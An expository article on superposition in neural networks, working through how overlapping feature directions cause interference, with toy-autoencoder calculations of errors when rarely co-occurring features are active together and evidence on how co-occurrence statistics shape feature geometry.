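# Superposition interference and errors on rare feature combinations

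## Features, directions and interference

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. Each property gets a direction in the space of the layer's activations, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so some overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced this effect in small networks and described the resulting interference, in which a measurement of one property also picks up part of any overlapping property that is present. Superposition is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their internal computations. It is relevant to errors a network might make when two properties that rarely occur together appear in the same input.

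### Activation vectors and overlap

A layer with *m* dimensions turns each input into a list of *m* numbers, its activation vector *h*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the photograph contains a dog", and its value is zero when the property is absent. Most work on superposition assumes that *h* is approximately a sum over features:

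$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature *i*, and $w_i$ is its feature direction, the vector it adds to the activations when active. The activations for a French text about cooking would be roughly the French direction times the French feature's value, plus the cooking direction times the cooking feature's value, plus similar terms for the text's other features.

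This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has decent support. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) cites directions that researchers have found for languages, board-game states and places, and experiments in which a change along such a direction changed the network's output. The hypothesis does not fit every case. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, each of which takes up two dimensions.

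There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define it as a property that most people would recognise, while Elhage and colleagues lean towards a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The choice matters for rare combinations because "living female soccer player" could be one feature with its own direction or three features that happen to be active together, and its parts can interfere with one another only in the second case.

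Suppose every feature direction has length one. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles, 1 when they are the same, and −1 when they are opposite. A space of *m* dimensions holds at most *m* directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a layer with more features than dimensions must have some overlap. Stevinson and colleagues give the examples of ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B, a language model that computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments) from 4,096 dimensions.

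How much overlap does the count force? A result known as the Welch bound puts the largest overlap in the layer, ignoring its sign, at no less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

With each class or token as one feature, that comes to only about 0.03 for ResNet-18 and 0.015 for Llama 3 8B. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension. A shortage of dimensions therefore explains slight overlap everywhere, but a large overlap between two particular features has to come from training.

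A useful representation needs more than overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add a second condition to their definition of superposition, which is that some decoder can recover the feature values from *h* to within a stated tolerance. The tolerance applies to the error averaged over inputs, so a code can meet it and still have large errors on a few of them.

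### The readout of one feature

To detect feature *j*, a later part of the network can project *h* onto $w_j$, that is, take the inner product of the two. The result is the readout of feature *j*. Putting the sum for *h* into the projection gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own value, because a direction of length one has an inner product of 1 with itself. The second term is the interference, which is the sum of every other feature's value times its overlap with *j*. An inactive feature has $f_i = 0$, so it adds no interference, however large its overlap.

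Overlap and interference are easy to confuse, but overlap is fixed once training ends, while interference changes from input to input. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses "interference" to mean the overlap itself, which obscures the difference.

In a layer with 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand, about ten features are active at a time, so the interference in any readout has about ten terms. If no feature's value exceeds 1 and no overlap exceeds 0.03, the interference cannot exceed about 0.3, and it will usually be much smaller because positive and negative terms cancel. A network can tolerate interference of this size, but a single overlap of 0.8 could cause errors on inputs where the overlapping feature is active.

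A network need not read a feature along that feature's own direction. Shi and colleagues write the general readout with a separate direction $v_j$, so interference depends on the overlaps between $v_j$ and the other features' directions. Training can tilt $v_j$ away from a neighbouring feature's direction to reduce interference, in which case the angle between the two feature directions is only a rough guide to the interference between them.

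Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in a passage and found that "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas". Since the two words often occur together, the contribution was mostly correct. Such interference helps only as long as the correlation in the training data holds.

### Simultaneous and alternating interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between two features, A and B. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network must detect that the other is absent. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network must detect both without registering the extra signal as, say, A at double strength.

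The sign of the overlap affects which of these produces an error. The table gives the readout of A when each feature has the value 0 or 1 and the overlap is 0.6 or −0.6.

| Features present | Readout of A, overlap 0.6 | Readout of A, overlap −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| A and B | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose the network counts A as present whenever the readout is above 0.5. With positive overlap, it gets the joint case right but also detects A when only B is present, which is an alternating error. With negative overlap, it handles B alone correctly but misses A when both are present. For a single pair of on-off features, a different threshold would fix either problem (0.8 in the first column, 0.2 in the second). But many neighbours of both signs affect a real readout, and features can take intermediate values. A alone at 0.4 gives the same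 readout as A and B together at full strength in the last column. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect interference to be worse for continuous features than for binary ones.

Simultaneous and alternating interference also differ in how often they arise. If A and B are independent and each is active with probability $p$, both are active with probability $p^2$, and exactly one is active with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is close to $2p$ when $p$ is small. At $p = 0.01$, both are active once in 10,000 inputs and exactly one is active about once in 50. As features become rarer, the benefit of representing them and the harm from alternating interference both shrink roughly in proportion to $p$, while the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition, and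 that it has little effect for rare, uncorrelated features.

Shi and colleagues consider an extreme case with two on-off features stored in a single dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so their overlap is −1 and $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive *h* means the first feature is active, and a negative *h* means the second is. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can recover the features exactly when at most one is active. When both are active, *h* is zero, just as it is when neither is, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart, and the ReLU reports both features as absent. This failure adds little to the average error when the features are rare. If each feature is active independently with probability *p*, the expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with *p* for a code that stores one feature perfectly and always reports the other as absent. The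 shared code therefore has lower expected error whenever *p* is below one half.

Less extreme angles give partial failures. With three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, every overlap is −0.5, so two features active together at full strength each have a readout of 0.5.

Co-activation is common, even though any given pair of features is rarely active together. The layer with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs. If the features are independent, each pair is active together on one in a million inputs, so an average of about fifty pairs are active on each input. A co-active pair risks an error only if its overlap is unusually large. Real features are not independent, however. Some pairs are active together far more often than the rate of $p^2$ expected under independence, and others never are. For example, the current word cannot complete both "social security" and "prime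 factors", so Gurnee and colleagues regard such phrases as ideal candidates for superposition.

### Neurons that respond to several features

Researchers often first notice superposition through polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer, one neuron each, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so their overlap is zero and a readout along either direction returns that feature's value without interference. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that a definition of superposition must refer to directions, not neurons.

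A layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that correspond to more than one feature, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes. But these mixed neurons can also appear in layers that have more than enough neurons for every feature, where the random starting weights happened to place several features on one neuron and training left them there. According to Gurnee and colleagues, one neuron is enough to demonstrate mixing, but demonstrating superposition conclusively requires finding more features than there are neurons. An error that a network makes while a mixed neuron is active therefore does not prove that there was interference.

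### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

In a small artificial network, the experimenter chooses the features and can look up their directions in the weights, but researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions in a large trained network.

A linear probe is a simple classifier for one named property. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activation vectors, and fits a direction *v* and an offset *b* so that $v \cdot h + b$ is positive when the property is present and negative when it is not. She then tests the probe on unseen inputs. Success shows that the property can be read off linearly, but not that the network uses it. Failure is also ambiguous. In the one-dimensional code above, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance at every *p*, even though a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when *p* is small. The choice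 of examples also affects what a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe trained on the names of politicians and on random words may learn to detect people in general.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, small network that takes the activation vector *h*, computes a long list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from these:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

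The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. The columns of *D* form the dictionary, a set of directions that usually far outnumber the dimensions. Training adjusts the parameters to make the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ close to *h* while keeping few coefficients active. Ideally, each dictionary direction matches one feature direction of the original network, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee this. Training can merge features that often occur together, because representing their combination with one coefficient keeps fewer coefficients active than representing them separately. Shi and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The size of the dictionary is not a measure of the number of features either, since the researcher chooses it. One dictionary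 for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever active. The overlap between two dictionary directions is therefore an estimate of the overlap between feature directions, and its error is hard to know.

### The claim under examination

Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition causes little interference when features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely active at the same time. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never appear in the same text and so could use the same dimensions. This suggests that the network should make errors on a text about both.

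The claim is that networks tolerate overlap between features that seldom occur together, and therefore fail when those features do occur together. This depends on more than the readout equation. Training must have given the rare pair a large overlap, and the resulting interference must survive the rest of the network. Later layers may remove it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from the argument that a network which computes with overlapping features has to correct such spurious activations to work at all.

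## Toy autoencoders with two overlapping features active at once

Errors on inputs with two active features are easiest to study in the small autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs themselves, and the feature directions are the columns of a single weight matrix, so simple arithmetic gives the network's output for any combination of active features.

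### The network and its data

Each input is a list of *d* feature values. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Write $p = 1 - S$ for the probability that it is active. The features are independent of one another. The network computes

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The matrix *W* has *m* rows and *d* columns, with *m* smaller than *d*, and column *i* is the feature direction $w_i$. Multiplying *h* by $W^\top$ projects it onto every feature direction, so the same matrix both stores the features and reads them out. The bias *b* adds a constant to each readout before the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error

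$$L = \mathbb{E} \sum_i I_i \, (f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ is a number that the experimenters chose to make some features count for more. Nothing forces the directions to have length one, and a direction of length zero means that the network ignores the feature.

Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the *m* most important features (or a rotated version of them) and drops the rest, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, sparsity changes the solution. The smallest example had five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the trained network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, Elhage and colleagues found that it represented the four most important features as two opposite pairs and still dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

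A larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions showed more of these shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length one. A feature in an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The measured values clustered at 1/2 and a few other fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The shapes occupied orthogonal subspaces, so a feature could interfere only with others in its own shape. For example, thirty dimensions filled with opposite pairs hold 60 features, and only 30 of the 1,770 possible pairings overlap.

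Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of these results. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but they were much less sure about the shapes, which they suspected were partly specific to the toy model.

### Two features in opposite directions

With two features and one dimension, the superposed solution is the code $h = f_1 - f_2$ described earlier. If the features are on-off, this code fails only when both are active. The table compares it, for $p = 0.01$, with a code that stores only the first feature.

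| Features active | Share of inputs | Squared error, opposite pair | Squared error, first feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.99% | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.01% | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The opposite pair has one-fiftieth of the average error of the code that leaves out the second feature ($2p^2$ against $p$), but it has a larger error when both features are active.

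A standard measure of fit hides this even more thoroughly. Shi and colleagues calculate the share of each feature's variance that the ReLU readout recovers:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The average score is about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$ and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The readout still fails on every joint input at every $p$, and only a test on joint inputs would reveal this.

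Features with intermediate values fail less completely. If the first has value 0.9 and the second 0.6, then *h* is 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 for the first feature, a third of its true value, and 0 for the second. The first feature alone at 0.3 would produce the same activation.

### Three features at 120 degrees

Three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to each other, which gives each pair an overlap of −0.5. When only one feature is active, at value *t*, the other two readouts are −*t*/2. The ReLU sets these to zero, so the reconstruction is exact.

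When two features are active at full strength, the network detects both but outputs only 0.5 for each. The activation vector contains enough information for a better estimate, but the tied readout doesn't use it. The vector equals $-w_3$, which no single feature can produce, and a decoder that knew at most two features were active could work out that both had the value 1.

With all three active at the same value, the information itself is gone, because the directions sum to zero:

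$$h = t\,(w_1 + w_2 + w_3) = 0$$

An empty input also gives zero, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Shi and colleagues point out that raising *t* increases the reconstruction error without limit but leaves *h* unchanged. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features never changes *h*, so values of 1, 0.6 and 0.5 produce the same activation as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.

At $p = 0.01$, three given features are active together on one input in a million, so this failure adds even less to the average loss than the failure in the opposite pair.

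### Five features in a pentagon

The opposite pair and the triangle lose features that are present, and a pentagon can also produce a feature that is absent. The pentagon's five unit directions, labelled A to E in order around the circle, are 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31, and features two steps apart have one of cos 144° = −0.81.

Suppose A and C are both active at value 1. Each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. B lies between them and is inactive, but it picks up 0.31 from each, so its readout is 0.62, the highest in the layer. D and E each have a readout of 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.5.

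When A alone is active, its neighbours B and E have false readouts of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes them but also reduces A's readout to 0.69. The table shows the network's final outputs with that bias.

| Active at value 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A and C, the bias pushes both present features below zero and leaves only B. The neighbouring features A and B each have a readout of 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 without the bias, so the network overestimates them but detects the right two. With the bias, their outputs happen to be exactly right, and more accurate than the output when A is active alone. Whether joint activity causes an error therefore depends on which two features are active, even among five equally rare features in a regular arrangement. Of the ten possible pairs, five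 are neighbours and five have an absent feature between them.

In the trained pentagons, the directions were somewhat longer than one, which Elhage and colleagues explain as compensation for the shrinking effect of the bias. The extra length does not let the model reconstruct A and C when both are active. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, the model reconstructs any single feature at value 1 exactly and outputs zero for the others, but for A and C together it outputs only B, at 0.45.

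Nor would a better decoder help, because of an exact identity:

$$w_A + w_C = 2\cos 72^\circ \; w_B \approx 0.62 \, w_B$$

A and C at full strength produce the same activation as B alone at 0.62. A decoder that looks for the fewest active features that explain the activation would return B.

B has the highest readout whenever the weaker of A and C has more than 0.62 times the value of the stronger, so the two values need not be equal. When values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the training data, this happens on about 38% of the inputs where only A and C are active. On the rest, the stronger feature has the highest readout, although interference from the other reduces it.

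### Why training leaves these errors in place

The loss is an average over inputs, and we can split it by the number of active features:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \Pr(k \text{ features active}) \; L_k$$

Here $L_k$ is the average error on inputs with exactly *k* active features. As the features become sparser, $L_0$ and $L_1$ dominate the sum. Elhage and colleagues analysed these two terms and left those for two or more active features to the reader. For five features at $p = 0.05$, about 20% of inputs have one active feature and about 2% have more than one. Roughly 1% have two active features with an inactive one between them in the pentagon.

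When an input has a single active feature, negative overlap adds no error because the ReLU sets the resulting negative readouts to zero. Training therefore favours negative overlap wherever the space allows it. But when two features are active, negative overlap makes them cancel each other, which causes the missed features in all three shapes.

Suppose a change to the weights removed the opposite pair's squared error of 2 on joint inputs but added an average of 0.001 over all inputs, perhaps by crowding other features. At $p = 0.01$, removing the joint error would lower the average error by only 0.0002, so training would not favor the change. At $p = 0.1$, it would lower the average error by 0.02, and training would favor the change. More data from the same distribution would not alter either result, because joint inputs would still make up the same share of the total.

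An exact solution of the two-feature case shows the same trade in reverse. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the case without a bias and found an additional arrangement for dense, important features, in which both weights are about 0.71 with the same sign. Each output is then the mean of the two feature values. This is exactly right when both features are active at the same value, and wrong when only one is active. With equally important features and the weights held at those values, the expected errors are

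$$\text{opposite directions: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{same direction: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Opposite directions have lower error than the shared direction when *p* is below 4/7, and higher error when *p* is above it. The network is accurate on whichever inputs are common.

Elhage and colleagues also varied how often one feature in the regular pentagon was active. When it became more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved towards it, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature was no longer represented. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives a general explanation, which is that a frequent feature interferes with others on many training examples, so the same overlap adds more to the loss.

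A proof about a similar model supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as $t^3$, removed the bias and let feature values be positive or negative. They measured how much a layer of *m* dimensions can reduce the expected error compared with always outputting zero. Without overlap, the reduction is at most of order $pm$. With overlap and the cubic function, it is of order $pm^3$, provided that there are more than $m^3$ features and *p* is below roughly $1/m^3$. The construction stores about $m^3$ features, so at that sparsity no more than about one of them is active at a time on average. The proven gain over a code without overlap is largest when the data contain few collisions between features.

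### How often some rare pair occurs

The earlier example of a layer with 10,000 features had about fifty active pairs per input. With a million independent features, each active with probability 0.0001, an average input has 100 active features, and the expected number of active pairs is

$$\frac{10^6 \times (10^6 - 1)}{2} \times (10^{-4})^2 \approx 5{,}000$$

Any particular pair appears on average once in 100 million inputs. If a network were trained on that many inputs, about 37% of all pairs would never appear in its training data, including more than 1,800 of the 5,000 pairs active on the next input.

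The number of errors depends on how many of these pairs overlap badly. If every feature had one opposite partner and no other overlap, as in the tidiest toy solutions, only one pair in a million would collide, and a collision would occur on about one input in 200. In pentagons, each feature produces a false reading with two partners, so collisions would occur on about one input in 100. Such errors would still be rare, but far more frequent than one in 100 million.

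Such tidy layouts would need hundreds of thousands of dimensions for a million features. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B, nearly every pair of those features must overlap slightly. Randomly chosen directions would typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$. The 100 active features, each at value 1, would then add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.16 to every readout. Any one absent feature would be unlikely to cross a detection threshold of 0.5, but about 700 of the million would. Each of these false readings would come from many small overlaps adding up, not from a single pair.

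How serious this is depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues review results showing that a single fixed linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$ if it must work for every combination of *k* active features. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation needs a width of only order $k \log(d/k)$, given suitable directions. For 100 active features, $k^2$ is 10,000 and $k \log(d/k)$ is about 900, so a layer of 4,096 dimensions could plausibly hold enough information for the sparse decoder but not for the linear readout. These numbers only indicate rough scale, because the constants in both results matter and a trained layer's directions need not be random.

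### Assumptions, and toys that tolerate more overlap

The three collisions follow from the geometry, but their relevance to larger networks is less certain because it depends on how Elhage and colleagues set up the task.

The features in the basic experiments are independent, unlike real features, and the count of 5,000 pairs also assumes independence. If the features that collide hardly ever occur together in the real world, collisions will be rarer than the count suggests.

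The network also received its features as separate numbers, whereas a language model receives text and has to compute them.

Finally, the task was reconstruction, which penalises an error in any feature, including false readings for absent ones. Most networks use their features only to produce some other output, so an error that does not affect that output does not matter. They can also do more to correct interference than a single bias and ReLU allow. Elhage and colleagues trained a related network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons to compute the absolute value of each feature. In one solution, two features shared a neuron, which let one interfere heavily with the other. Another neuron suppressed the affected output enough to make the false positive negative, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

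How much overlap a toy model learns depends on its training objective. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a LessWrong post, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU and trained a network to store 100 features in two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and other features could have values of up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. The network learned a usable direction for many of the features. When Roe and Goldstein activated each feature alone, the correct output was the highest for 31 of the 100. In sparser settings, it was easy to get more than 50 right. If 100 directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.998. Roe and Goldstein conclude that the number of nearly perpendicular directions does not always limit how many features a network can represent, though they say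 they spent about 30 hours on the work and are not confident in it.

Commenters objected that ignoring false activations makes the task far too easy. If the loss ignores the other 99 outputs, the network has no reason to keep them near zero, and dozens of features would appear active at once to a later layer that used them. Roe and Goldstein accept that the experiment works because the loss selects the target's term, but think real networks might have an effective way to handle heavy interference. They note that the usual loss for classifiers also depends only on the probability given to the correct class. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the class probabilities must sum to one, so a high score for a wrong class lowers the probability of the correct one.

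*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that, in its toy model, networks that represented many more features with overlapping directions had lower loss than networks of the same width that represented fewer. Their loss fell in inverse proportion to width, almost regardless of how feature frequencies were distributed, and the paper reports the same pattern in large language models. This is evidence that heavy overlap is good for average performance, but average loss can fall while the error on a particular joint input stays large, as it does in the opposite pair.

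Roe and Goldstein's network has the same gap, because its test activated one feature at a time and the competing features never exceeded a tenth of the target's maximum value during training. If two features 36 degrees apart are both active at full strength in an evenly spaced version of the network, the activation vector points exactly at the feature midway between them. That feature is inactive but gets the highest readout, as B does in the pentagon.

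## How co-occurrence in training data decides which features overlap

Most of the toy networks discussed so far had independent features, but some pairs of real features often occur together and others rarely do. The claim examined here requires training to give large, harmful overlaps to the pairs that rarely occur together. Toy experiments with correlated features mostly support this, but in networks trained on word lists from real text, features that often occur together also have large overlaps.

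### Correlated and anti-correlated features

Elhage and colleagues changed how they generated the inputs to their ReLU autoencoder. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all zero, depending on a single random draw, and each active feature got its own random value. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature could be active in any input.

When two pairs of anti-correlated features were represented in two dimensions, the features in each pair took opposite directions. When the features in each pair were correlated instead, they were at right angles, so each had to share its dimension with a feature from the other pair. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were also nearly at right angles, so almost all the overlap was between features from different sets.

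Three correlated pairs in two dimensions produced a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues report that six independent features do not form a hexagon. Suppose the directions are labelled A to F in order, with pairs AB, CD and EF. Neighbours are 60 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.5. When A and B are both active at value 1, each has a readout of 1.5, C and F have readouts of 0, and D and E have negative readouts, which the ReLU removes. Shortening every direction to a squared length of 2/3 makes the output exactly right. If A were active alone, as can happen when features are independent, B and F would get false readings.

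Two of the pairs can still be active on the same input, though this is rare when features are sparse. When A, B, C and D all have value 1, the shortened hexagon outputs 1 for B and C but 0 for A and D, because A and D point in opposite directions and cancel. This is the kind of error the claim predicts, and it affects features from sets that are seldom active together.

The expected loss of each arrangement explains where the features are placed. In this example, two on-off features must share one dimension. Each is active with probability *p*, and both are active with probability *q*. The table compares opposite directions of length one with a single shared direction of squared length 1/2. Neither arrangement has a bias term.

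| Arrangement | Squared error, both active | Squared error, one active | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 2 | 0 | $2q$ |
| Same direction | 0 | 0.5 | $p - q$ |

Opposite directions have the lower expected error when *q* is below *p*/3, meaning the second feature appears in fewer than a third of the inputs that contain the first. If the two features never occur together, opposite directions cause no error.

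When two features share a direction, the network makes errors on inputs where their values differ. Elhage and colleagues made the features in three correlated pairs more frequent, and the pairs merged one after another. The features in all three pairs kept separate directions while they were active on up to about 5% of inputs, and all three pairs had merged by about 25%. For a merged pair *a* and *b*, the network stores roughly their sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards their difference, so values of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same activation as 0.5 and 0.5. If *a* appeared without *b*, the network would output both at half strength, but the training data contained no such input.

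Correlations also make the set of overlapping features more consistent across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that, when inputs were correlated, small classifiers trained from different random starts agreed more closely on which classes overlapped.

### Two sets of features that never meet

A larger toy model shows how wide the difference can become. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a similar autoencoder on two sets of 100 features in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose results they ask readers to treat with low confidence. In each input, two random features from one set were active, with values between 0 and 1, and all features in the other set were inactive.

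The note examines the entries of $W^\top W$, which give the effect of each feature on the readout of every other. The weights between features in different sets varied more than those between features in the same set, and included very large negative values.

Co-activation rates can account for this. If both sets are equally common, a given pair within a set is active together on only one input in 9,900. But an active feature always has a partner from its own set, so a feature with large negative overlaps throughout its set would often lose part of its signal. Features from different sets are never active together, so a large negative overlap between them adds no error in training, whereas a large positive one would produce false readings.

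Suppose an input activates one feature from each set, and their directions have length one and an overlap of −0.8. If both features have value 1, they nearly cancel, as features two steps apart in the pentagon did. If the values are 1 and 0.5, the readouts are 0.6 and −0.3, so the weaker feature disappears and the stronger one is underestimated. Other pairs from the two sets have little overlap, so both features would be read out with little error. Two active features from each set would make four cross-set pairs, so a pair with strong overlap would be more likely. These errors follow from the weights, since the training data contained no input of this kind.

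The toy models support the premise for networks with a ReLU and fewer dimensions than features. They are weaker evidence about layers with thousands of dimensions, where there is less reason for any two features to point in opposite directions.

### Overlap that helps reconstruction

Both experiments above used artificial correlations, whereas Prieto and colleagues took theirs from real text. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into passages of 20 lines or paragraphs. For each passage, they recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words it contained, excluding common words such as prepositions, and treated each word as an on-off feature. They then trained the same kind of autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages. The true features and their directions are both known.

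Related words ended up with similar directions. With 200 dimensions, groups such as verbs, sports and proper names formed distinct clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

Their explanation starts from a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU. Measure each feature from its average value, and suppose that the features are so correlated that all their variation fits into the layer's *m* dimensions. The best linear autoencoder then reconstructs every feature exactly, and the interference in the readout of feature *i* is

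$$\sum_{j \neq i} f_j \, (w_i \cdot w_j) = \left(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right) f_i$$

A feature's own direction supplies a fraction $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ of its value, and other features supply the rest. If two features always have equal values, each direction can have a squared length of 1/2, so that each readout gets half its value from the other feature. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to *m*, whereas they would add up to *d* if each of the *d* features had a direction of length one.

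Text only approximately fits this description, so a network trained on it needs the ReLU as well. A test with 12 artificial features shows how the balance between the two methods changes with the number of dimensions. The features were correlated like months of the year, with neighbours often active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged them in a circle, as the linear one did. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

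In the network trained on Wikipedia, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames are too rare to get nearly independent directions. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, its reconstruction score was close to zero. On held-out passages, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, and other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. The network reconstructed "Christmas" alone as about 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1, and other words again helped in 81% of the passages that contained it. Words such as "December" and "day" supplied much of the difference.

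Some words gain less from their neighbours than others do. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to their chosen standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

### Circles and clusters in language models

Researchers have found similar geometry in language models, although its cause is harder to establish. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to answer questions that require counting forward through days or months, so the circles do more than save space. Researchers are still studying the exact shape. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether activations between two weekdays reflect movement around the ring or a shift caused by the surrounding text.

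Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, and its representations of the numbers formed circles even though no number was correlated with another in the training data. The network needed the sine and cosine of an angle to do the sum, and plotting those two values against each other gives a circle.

For months, there is good evidence that word statistics matter. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. They start from word embeddings, which are vectors learned from the words that appear near each other, and use the quantity

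$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together, and $P_i P_j$ is the probability expected by chance. Under the theory's assumptions and with enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors equals $M_{ij}$. This value is −2 for words that never occur close together, 0 for words that do so as often as expected by chance, and about 0.67 for words that do so twice as often as that. The formula predicts that the months form a loop, and it closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

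In one experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months and retrained the embeddings. With a moderate number of dimensions, the months' vectors still formed a circle. Many other words also vary with the season, and embeddings with limited dimensions capture such broad patterns before the details of particular pairs. January and February can therefore have similar vectors even if they never share a sentence in the training data. To predict how much two features overlap, we also need to know which other features they occur with.

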